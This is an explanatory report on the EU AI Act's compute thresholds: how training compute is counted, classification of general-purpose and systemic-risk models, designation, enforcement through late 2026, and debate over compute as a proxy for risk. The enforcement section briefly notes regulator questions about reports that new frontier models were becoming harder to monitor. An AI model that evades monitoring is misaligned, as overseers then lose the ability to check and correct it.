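For the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission wants developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues use a narrower rule, counting computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs specific to the model's current state. The table compares how the two rules treat different kinds of computation.

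| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training the final model's parameters | Included | Included |
| Training an encoder that becomes part of the model | Included | Included, but another of their rules counts only the largest part |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Included, even for discarded samples | Excluded if other models could use the data |
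| Generating synthetic data that is public | Excluded | Excluded if other models could use the data |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | Excluded | Excluded if the parent stays fixed |
| Training a separate reward model | Excluded | Excluded unless the two models train each other |
| Failed experiments | Excluded | Excluded |

The Commission also uses a narrower definition for models outside the stricter tier, counting only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A model can therefore have a lower compute total for the one-third rule than for the 10²⁵ test.

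The Commission counts the compute used to train any existing parameters that a developer builds into a model, which would include separately trained encoders. Erben and colleagues also add up the parts of a multimodal model, even if the developer trained them separately. But for models that start from existing parameters, they count only the part with the most compute. If a developer joins the text model from the example to an image model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, adding the two gives 1.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while counting only the larger gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

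Those who favor counting only the largest model's training compute argue that joining models mostly reuses abilities the parts already have. They admit that a developer could hide compute this way by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The argument is also weak for multimodal models, because a language model with an encoder can answer questions about a photograph that neither part could answer alone. The Commission's rule, which adds the compute of the parts together, suits multimodal models better.

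Image generators raise a similar problem. If the language model predicts image tokens itself, the developer can reasonably count it and its decoder as one model. A separate generator such as DALL·E 3 receives only text from the language model, and the two keep their own parameters. The Commission's wording about combined weights suggests that each has its own compute total. Erben and colleagues reach the same conclusion for models that work together without changes to their parameters. However, their annex also counts every component when a developer combines separately trained models, and it doesn't define "combining".

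A developer might also train such a pair together briefly so that the generator follows descriptions more closely. The guidelines do not specify whether this makes them one model. If it does, a small amount of joint training adds all the compute that went into the generator to the model's total. If it doesn't, a developer could count the compute for two closely integrated networks separately.

Developers can also merge models by averaging their parameters. Suppose one copy of the text model receives 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of image training and another copy receives the same amount of audio training. Erben and colleagues count the shared text training once, so the merged model's total is 10.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding the full totals of the two copies would count the text training twice and give 16.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's annex includes the training of merged models without mentioning this overlap.

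### Synthetic data, distillation and reinforcement learning

Developers often use one model to write training data for another, such as captions for images. The European Commission counts the forward passes that generate this data toward the second model's training compute, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100.

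The compute used to write captions can decide whether a multimodal model crosses the threshold. Suppose the developer in the example had added only 8.5 trillion image, audio and video tokens, for a total of 9.87 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and had also used a 70-billion-parameter model to write 2 trillion tokens of captions. At two operations per parameter per token, and ignoring the compute needed to process the images, writing the captions takes 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP. By the Commission's count, the total is then about 1.015 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold, even if the developer discarded half the captions. If the developer published the captions, the total would fall back to 9.87 × 10²⁴ FLOP without any change to the model.

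The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public material. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate any data that other developers could reuse, to avoid treating a company that makes its own data differently from one that buys it. But they acknowledge that a recital in the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include. The Commission's rule is closer to the Act but harder to apply, because a company that buys a private set of captions may not know how much compute was used to generate them.

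It is also unclear what counts as synthetic data. A speech recognition model that transcribes a million hours of video generates new text, but the text records what people said. Erben and colleagues exclude data preprocessing from the count, and this may cover transcription. The guidelines have no explicit rule for transcription, but their general rule could include it because the transcripts help the model learn.

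In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger parent. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the parent. Erben and colleagues also exclude it if the parent stays fixed, but they count the compute used to run the parent to produce training signals for the smaller model. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, a distilled version of a general-purpose model is still a general-purpose model because the original compute carries over. That is hard to reconcile with the annex's explicit exclusion, but it fits better with the guidelines' view that everything a provider does after the main training run belongs to the same model. A company that distils its own multimodal model into a small version for phones can find support for either reading.

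In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The attempts may take most of the compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only about 10¹¹ to train on it. A developer that applied the usual formula only to the training step would miss more than 99% of this compute.

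Erben and colleagues include the search because the games depended on the model's state at the time. The same reasoning applies to an agent that learns to operate a computer and must read dozens of screenshots before it gets a score. The Commission's general rule also points to including the agent's attempts, since they contribute to what the model can do. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train reward models, which score the attempts, but do not mention the compute used to run them.

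The amount of compute used after the main training run varies widely. DeepSeek devoted about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to this later training, mostly to improve reasoning. For AllenAI's Tülu 405B, one method of training on preferred answers took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. This would reduce paperwork, but in the 1.008 × 10²⁵ example, 20% is about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than the amount by which the model exceeds the threshold.

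### Checking a declared figure

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU threshold, a since-revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary system all rely on figures that developers report themselves. None of the three set up an independent technical way to check those figures.

The simplest check is to compare the parameter estimate with the hardware estimate. Because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, Erben and colleagues treat only a very large gap, such as a factor of ten, as implausible. This check would miss a developer that reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 1.3 × 10²⁵. The developer also supplies the numbers for both methods, so it could make the two estimates agree. A regulator could make a third estimate from the electricity used in training, but the developer might supply that figure too.

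Cloud companies have more independent records. They already record which chips a customer rented and for how long, because they need this information for billing. Ansari considers such records usable now, but they do not cover chips that a developer owns, and a developer can split its work between several cloud companies. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need help from other governments. Some large cloud companies also develop models, which makes their records less independent.

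Software can help to interpret the records. In one set of tests, classifiers used signs such as power consumption and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against developers that try to disguise their work. Meters on the chips would be harder to evade. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but they are meant for debugging, and software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough.

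Even a perfect meter would not settle disputes about which operations to include. It could count the operations on a chip but not show whether they were used to train the final model, caption pictures that the developer later discarded, or run a safety test that the rules exclude. For a multimodal model, a regulator would also need to know where the encoder came from, which parameters were frozen and how many tokens each modality produced. Erben and colleagues suggest asking developers for diagrams of how data moves through each phase of training, with token counts for text and similar figures for other modalities.

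They also propose looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. The relationship they use between compute and performance comes mainly from language models, so text benchmarks could miss a large amount of compute spent on video. A good result can also have an innocent explanation, such as better data or distillation from a stronger model. Employees would know which explanation is right, and the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

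## How the EU AI Act decides which models carry extra obligations

Training compute became the main trigger for the AI Act's stricter tier late in the negotiations. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or controlling borders, and did not clearly cover chatbots that could be used for many different tasks. The European Parliament and the member states were still amending the text when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released.

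In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for duties on every "foundation model", meaning a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many purposes. Spain, which represented the member states in the talks that autumn, suggested tiers instead, with heavier duties for the most capable models and for systems with very many users. The negotiators considered identifying these by training compute, capability tests and user numbers. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct. The political agreement of December 2023 placed some duties on every general-purpose model and more on a small group. Training compute became the trigger with a fixed threshold, while user numbers and several other criteria went into an annex that guides the Commission's case-by-case decisions.

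The negotiators set the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP just below the training compute of the leading models of the time, without evidence that danger begins at that amount. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission explained soon after the agreement that the threshold captured GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The recital that explains the thresholds, part of which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, sets a more demanding standard, which is that they should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

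### Deciding whether a model is general-purpose

Both sets of duties apply only to general-purpose AI models, so a developer must first determine whether its model is one before considering the stricter tier. Article 3(63) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, however the developer releases the model. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The definition contains no numbers, so a small company could dispute what "significant" and "competently" mean.

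Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model is likely to be general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images from text, or video from text. Language may be written or spoken, and computer code counts as text. The Commission chose this approximate test because it considered it unworkable to list the tasks that a general-purpose model must be able to do.

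The compute part of this criterion builds on another recital, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. The Commission considers 10²³ FLOP typical for a model of that size trained on a lot of data, but this is only a rough match. By the parameter formula, a model with exactly one billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10²³ FLOP. The language model with 3.8 billion parameters in the Commission's annex took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below that level.

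The Commission included models that generate language because, in its view, they can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other modality gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but the Commission included them too because a generator that follows written descriptions can produce almost any kind of picture or clip, and so can serve many purposes.

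Only a model's outputs count toward this criterion. A model that takes in photographs and recordings but writes text meets it because of the text, so adding vision to a language model never changes the result. A new type of output could, at least in theory, bring a model within the criterion. For example, a large model that only classified images would meet it once it could also describe them in sentences.

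Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises the Commission's broader consultation draft, which set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, covered text and images, and created a rebuttable presumption that models meeting both criteria were general-purpose. Developers would have had to prove otherwise. The final version raised the threshold to 10²³ FLOP, added video and speech, and replaced the presumption with a weaker "indicative criterion", which only indicates how the Commission will usually classify a model.

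The Commission chose the higher figure because it changed its reference models. Several examples in the draft had used less than 10²³ FLOP, but academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, so the Commission decided that they did not represent the models the Act should cover. The law firm Freshfields expected fewer models to qualify as a result. Even so, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be.

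The shortcut can give the wrong answer, and the Commission allows for exceptions in both directions. A model that meets the criterion but can do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose. A model that misses the criterion but is in fact broadly capable is. Most of the worked examples concern narrow models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold:

| What the model does | Does it meet the criterion? | Result if the model can do only this |
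|---|---|---|
| Transcribes speech | Yes, it generates text | Not general-purpose |
| Reads text aloud | Yes, it generates speech | Not general-purpose |
| Increases the resolution of images | Yes, according to the Commission | Not general-purpose |
| Fills in damaged parts of images | Yes, according to the Commission | Not general-purpose |
| Composes music with lyrics | Yes, sung lyrics count as speech | Not general-purpose |
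| Makes sound effects and some poor speech | Yes, it generates speech | Not general-purpose |
| Plays chess or video games | No | Not general-purpose |
| Models the weather or physical systems | No | Not general-purpose |

Two of the examples do not quite match the criterion they illustrate. A program that sharpens photographs starts from a photograph, yet the Commission treats it as meeting a criterion that mentions only text-to-image generation. This makes no difference for a narrow program, but it could matter for a large model that turned pictures into video without written instructions, because its developer would not know whether such output meets the criterion.

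In every row, the last column depends on what the model can do, and the modality gives only an initial indication. The Commission describes compute as an imperfect proxy for generality and says it may use benchmarks to assess generality in future. However, only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The capability test and the 10²⁵ presumption

A general-purpose model belongs in the stricter tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 requires an evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including indicators and benchmarks. A model enters the tier as soon as it has such capabilities, without needing a Commission decision.

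This standard is relative to the most advanced models, so the level of capability that others have to match rises when a better model appears. The Commission expects this and rejects a fixed level. A model could in principle stop being one of the most advanced without changing.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold is the same for a text model, a video generator and a model that handles both. Under Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks when technical progress makes this necessary. It might need to lower the compute threshold if better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, or raise it if the most advanced models are far more capable than GPT-4.

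The Act also does not presume that a model below 10²⁵ FLOP is harmless. On the wording of Article 51, a model trained with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that equalled the best models in the world would have high-impact capabilities and carry the extra duties. But the Commission had adopted no official benchmarks when it wrote the guidelines, and it reads the duty to notify as arising only when a model meets a requirement that leads to the presumption of high-impact capabilities. In July 2025, all such requirements concerned compute. The model's developer would therefore have no official score to check against and no clear duty to notify the Commission, which would probably have to find the model itself.

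A developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after its model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute or it becomes known that it will, whichever comes first. Because companies reserve chips long before they use them, the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run begins. Developers whose estimates fall below the threshold must keep tracking the model's total compute for the rest of its life.

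In the earlier example of a text model that gains images, audio and video, the two-week notification period arguably starts when the developer approves a plan to train the whole model, because the planned training compute is just over the threshold. If the plan keeps the language model frozen, the total stays below the threshold and the developer does not have to notify.

### Contesting the presumption

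A developer can send arguments against the classification with its notification. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission will assess whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The most direct argument is that the model cannot match the most advanced ones. To support it, the developer must supply benchmark results, or forecasts if training has not finished. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe the model's architecture, data, training methods, and input and output modalities.

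Modality could matter a good deal in such a case. The developer of a large video generator might point out that its model cannot write software, answer questions about chemistry or plan a long task, and so cannot match a leading language model in the areas that worry regulators most. The maze results that Wiedemer and colleagues reported for Veo 3 would weaken that argument, but solving mazes is far short of what the best language models can do.

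How far a model exceeds the threshold also matters. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 uses about half the compute that Epoch AI attributes to GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, so its developer could plausibly argue that it is no longer at the frontier. That would be much harder to argue for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

A developer might instead accept that its model is highly capable but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for this argument. If a model can imitate any voice and the developer adds a filter to prevent it, the model still belongs in the tier, and the filter counts towards the developer's duty to reduce the risk. The rule makes sense for a safeguard like GPT-4o's voice filter, which OpenAI could change without changing the model.

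The duties still apply while the Commission considers the developer's arguments. If the Commission intends to reject them, it sends the developer a draft decision, and the developer can see the file and respond. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Adding a modality could be such a change if the accepted arguments relied on its absence, for example if a model avoided the duties because it could produce only images and later gained the ability to generate text.

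### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also place a model in the stricter tier by decision, even if its training compute is below 10²⁵ FLOP. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), this panel has 60 experts. The Commission has to find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII. Springflod's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) reproduces them from the Official Journal. In shortened form, they are:

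- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens;
- (c) the training compute, or a stand-in such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- (d) the input and output modalities, the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each modality, and specific types of input and output, such as biological sequences;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
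- (f) the model's impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

The annex does not assign weights to its seven criteria. The recital on thresholds calls for an overall assessment, so a model does not need a high value on every criterion, and a high value on only one may not be enough to trigger the extra obligations.

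Point (d) makes modality a legal criterion but does not specify whether a given modality counts for or against extra obligations. It lists text to text, text to image and "multi-modality" as examples, but every model has some combination of inputs and outputs, and nothing in the wording makes three modalities more serious than one. The Commission could cite the point to argue that a model is more dangerous because it can operate a computer from screenshots, and a developer could cite it to argue that an image generator lacks the abilities that matter.

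The point refers to the modalities of the model, not those of the product, so the Commission could consider an ability that a developer has built but not released. GPT-4o's image output, for example, was unreleased for months. Because the Commission counts all later development as part of the same model, it does not matter when the developer switches the ability on.

The phrase about thresholds for each modality is harder to interpret. It might refer to test scores, such as the share of spoken questions that the best speech model answers correctly, or to separate amounts of training compute. If the strongest image generator had taken 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a single threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would not cover it, but a lower threshold for image generators could.

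Either reading leaves open which models to compare. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced general-purpose models, without separating them by modality. By that standard, an image generator could hardly qualify, because it would have to match language models at tasks it cannot attempt. If each model were instead compared with the best of its own kind, the leading system in every medium would qualify by definition, even if it could do little harm. The Commission could avoid both results by relying on the words "or an impact" in Article 51. It could argue that a video generator does not equal a language model in capability but could affect elections or public safety on a similar scale.

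No modality-specific threshold of this kind existed in July 2025. The annex contains no such figures, and the guidelines base the presumption only on compute thresholds, which do not vary by modality. There is no public sign that the Commission has issued any modality-specific thresholds since. Under point (d), the Commission must therefore consider thresholds that are not publicly available, and for now it can weigh modality only as one part of a general judgement when designating a model.

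The annex's reference to biological sequences can mainly affect broad models that also read or write such sequences, because designation applies only to general-purpose models. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that generated only protein sequences would not meet the output part of the 10²³ FLOP criterion, and its narrow range of tasks would confirm that it was outside the rules.

The European Commission may amend Annex XIII to specify and update the criteria without a new act of Parliament, using a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation (as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 52.4*). It could define the thresholds in point (d) or delete them. Other criteria may prove more useful in the meantime. The Commission has written, in its answers to questions about AI agents, that a model's autonomy and use of tools, which belong to point (e), "can be decisive" for a designation.

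The extra duties apply from the day the developer of a designated model learns of the decision. The developer can ask for a new assessment after six months at the earliest, and must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission can also designate a model whose developer failed to give the required notification. In that case, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the developer risks a fine.

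### Three models taken through the steps

The text model that gains vision was already general-purpose, because it writes text and its training compute is far above 10²³ FLOP. Vision affects the presumption only through the compute it adds, which depends on choices such as whether to freeze the language model. If the total stays below 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission could still designate the model. The new input would be relevant under point (d), but test results under point (e) would probably carry more weight. A clear improvement in interpreting laboratory photographs or operating a computer would be a better reason to designate the model than the presence of an image encoder alone.

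A video generator trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP meets the 10²³ criterion because it makes video from text, and if it can produce a broad range of scenes, it is probably general-purpose. Its developer must then document it and publish a summary of the training data. Below 10²⁵ there is no presumption of high-impact capabilities, and a designation would depend on the unresolved question of comparison. If the developer quadrupled the training compute to 2 × 10²⁵, the Act would presume such capabilities even if the extra compute had improved only visual details such as water and hair. The developer would have to notify the Commission and argue that the model should be exempt from the extra obligations.

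A speech transcription model can be trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, or even 10²⁶, and still not be a general-purpose model if transcription is all it does well. It then can't enter the stricter tier, for models with systemic risk, by presumption or designation. This changes if the developer also trains it to translate the recording, summarise it and answer questions about what the speakers meant. At some point its range of tasks becomes wide enough to make it a general-purpose model, but the guidelines set no numerical threshold for this. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would then go directly from having no duties under these rules to having all of them.

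### What the extra duties require

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. They must also give companies that build on their models the information those companies need, including the models' input and output modalities. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, unless they are in the stricter tier.

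Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models:

- The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that come from how it develops, releases or uses the model.
- It must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
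- It must protect the model and the physical infrastructure against theft and other security threats.

Serious incidents under the law include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law, according to AGORA's unofficial copy, *EU AI Act* (2024).

These duties are the same for every modality and continue for the whole life of the model. A provider that adds voice to a systemic-risk model in its third year therefore has to consider how voice affects the risks. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice or in another way that the Commission finds adequate.

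### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. In the first year, it offered to work informally with companies, especially those that had signed the Code. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force a few days before 2 August 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The duties on model providers already applied, although the Omnibus is often described as a delay to the whole Act.

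Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. The Commission's guidelines take a broad view of what counts as the same model. If a developer released a text model in June 2025 and added vision in 2026, it would still count as the same model under the guidelines, and the developer could argue that the later deadline still applied.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its new powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties, so the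 AI Office was already treating some models as posing systemic risk.

Mondaq describes two sets of information requests from the Commission. One covered safety and security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Arab 48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but said the requests concerned safety and security. It also noted that a request for information does not establish a breach.

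If a provider's answers to these requests are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model. Providers risk fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

By November, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. As described, the questions concern the models' behaviour rather than their ability to process images or produce speech.

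The same newsletter covers an open letter from The Future Society and other organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament. They object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. This criticism applies to every step of the classification, because a developer estimates its own compute, decides whether its model is narrow, and may be the only party that knows which abilities it has held back. The AI Office may be moving towards closer checks. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published by late November, invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models.

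As of early December 2026, there was no public record of the Commission designating a model under Annex XIII, accepting a developer's arguments against the presumption, or changing the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Some cases may be confidential, so a developer could have rebutted the presumption without the public knowing. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* reports that the Commission classified the service as a very large online search engine because it had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. That decision concerns the product and its audience and does not affect the tier of the models behind it.

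### Why Meta kept multimodal Llama models out of the EU

Meta has restricted its multimodal Llama models in the EU, and people often blame the AI Act. In July 2024, Meta told the news site Axios that it would release a multimodal Llama model in the coming months, but not in the EU, because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". When it released Llama 3.2 that September, it withheld the rights to the image-reading models from people living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. Europeans could still use products that others had built with those models. Meta kept the restriction for Llama 4 in April 2025.

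Axios reported that Meta's concern was data protection law, not the AI Act. Meta had planned to train on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram, but paused in June 2024 after the Irish data protection authority intervened. This fits the timing but does not fully explain why Meta treated multimodal models differently. Text posts also contain personal data, yet Meta kept offering its text-only models in Europe. Photographs may have seemed riskier because they show faces, or Meta may have wanted to pressure regulators by withholding the products they would miss most.

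The AI Act's triggers explain even less well why Meta released some models in Europe and withheld others. Llama 3.1 405B, a text-only model, was well above the EU compute threshold, and Meta released it in Europe in July 2024. The image-reading Llama 3.2 models that Meta withheld had 11 and 90 billion parameters and were built on smaller text models. If the stricter tier had been Meta's reason, it would have had more cause to withhold the large text model. The duties for general-purpose models would also not apply for about another year.

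Meta objected to how the Commission was implementing the Act. In July 2025 it refused to sign the Code of Practice, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported, and its head of global affairs complained of legal uncertainty. That uncertainty may have reinforced the decision to keep Llama 4 out of the EU. But a company that refuses the Code must still comply with the Act, and the Act has never required a developer to withhold a model because it can read images.

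## How well training compute tracks capability

The EU threshold is just below the training compute of the leading models of 2023. It is useful only if models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and more capable models tend to be more dangerous. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, defend compute as the best available measure for a first look at a model. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, considers compute a poor guide to risk.

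### From compute to risk

During pre-training, the long first phase of training on broad data, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the developer measures its average error, or loss. Loss falls in a regular way as the model and its training data grow. A common formula for this relationship, known as a scaling law, is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*P*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ,

where *L* is the loss, and *P* and *D* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. *E* is the error that remains however large the model gets, and researchers fit the other constants to the results of many smaller training runs. Since training compute is about 6 × *P* × *D*, a developer with more compute can increase *P*, *D* or both, and so lower the loss.

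Loss matters to a regulator only indirectly. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, and they accept that every link is imperfect. Nobody has measured the whole chain, but if each link had a correlation of, for example, 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

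The evidence is strongest for the link between compute and loss. Erben and colleagues reproduce Epoch AI's comparison of 231 language models, in which larger training runs clearly achieved lower loss. Compute also gives some indication of average performance across many tasks, but it doesn't reliably predict performance on any single task. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. Researchers later raised a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% by training it on good synthetic examples, using only about 2% more compute. Such small models still seem less flexible than larger ones when the subject changes.

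Training compute is therefore a reasonable, if rough, indicator for regulators looking for models with broad abilities. It is a much weaker indicator of whether a model has one particular dangerous skill, because a developer may be able to teach that skill with little compute.

Risk also depends on conditions outside the model, which training compute does not measure. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous if defenders use it more effectively than attackers, and more dangerous if many people want to misuse it.

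### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue for using training compute largely on practical grounds. A developer can estimate compute before training, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design. Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer could make a model score badly on a particular benchmark while keeping it almost as useful, but cutting compute without changing the algorithm makes the model worse.

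Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run at about $7 million and that of a 10²⁶ FLOP run at about $70 million. These figures are based on cheap chip rental and exclude staff and experiments. The protection weakens over time because the computation AI chips deliver per dollar doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $7 million run would cost less than $2 million after just over four years.

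They want regulators to use compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, which would then determine the safeguards each model needs. A cruder measure should trigger lighter duties. A developer above the threshold might have to notify the government, test its model and assess the risks. It might also have to take some precautions during training, provided it can drop them if the tests find little danger. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration before they order a full risk assessment.

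*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise rejects compute as a basis for deciding whether a risky activity may go ahead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a rule that can block a model's release needs better evidence than a compute figure, because wrongly blocking a useful model causes a much greater loss than making the developer of a harmless model do unnecessary registration paperwork.

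The AI Act mostly uses its training compute threshold as a filter to trigger notification and testing, but the threshold also triggers duties to reduce systemic risks and secure the model. Heim and Koessler think the Code of Practice should vary these measures according to test results, because they consider compute too rough a proxy to determine them alone.

### Hooker's objections

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds, as governments have used them, are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. She also pointed out in July 2024 that no model then in use met the 10²⁶ threshold in the US executive order. The order therefore focused on possible dangers from future models rather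 than from those already in use.

Hooker led the research lab at Cohere, which develops language models and could have to comply with such rules. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a summary for policymakers that draws on her essay, warns that thresholds could divert safety staff from near-term risks. It suggests thresholds that change over time, other measures alongside compute, and clearer rules for counting FLOP. On the other side of the debate, Heim co-wrote both the 2024 paper and the Joint Research Centre report by Erben and colleagues, so that report's replies to Hooker are not an independent check on his earlier argument.

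The dispute is partly about what a threshold is for. Heim and Koessler see good reason to cover models larger than any in use, because nobody yet knows what they can do. A threshold can serve that purpose even if no existing model exceeds it. Hooker's point is still a valid objection to a government relying on the threshold alone, since that would do nothing about harm from smaller models.

Erben and colleagues accept several of her objections, agreeing that efficient small models will catch up with older large ones, that neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ has a clear scientific justification, and that a fixed threshold will become outdated. In response, they would update the number and let the Commission designate dangerous models that fall below it. The second measure depends on the Commission using that power, which it has not publicly done.

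### Ways to stay below a threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines how developers could build highly capable models without crossing a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises four of the techniques it covers: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute than usual each time the finished model runs.

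When a developer enlarges an existing model or reuses its components, the Commission counts the compute used to train the reused parameters, so reuse lowers the total less than it appears to. The same applies to fine-tuning, but fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the pre-training compute, according to Ansari's earlier paper on hardware. A developer can therefore improve a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP considerably through fine-tuning and remain far below 10²⁵ FLOP.

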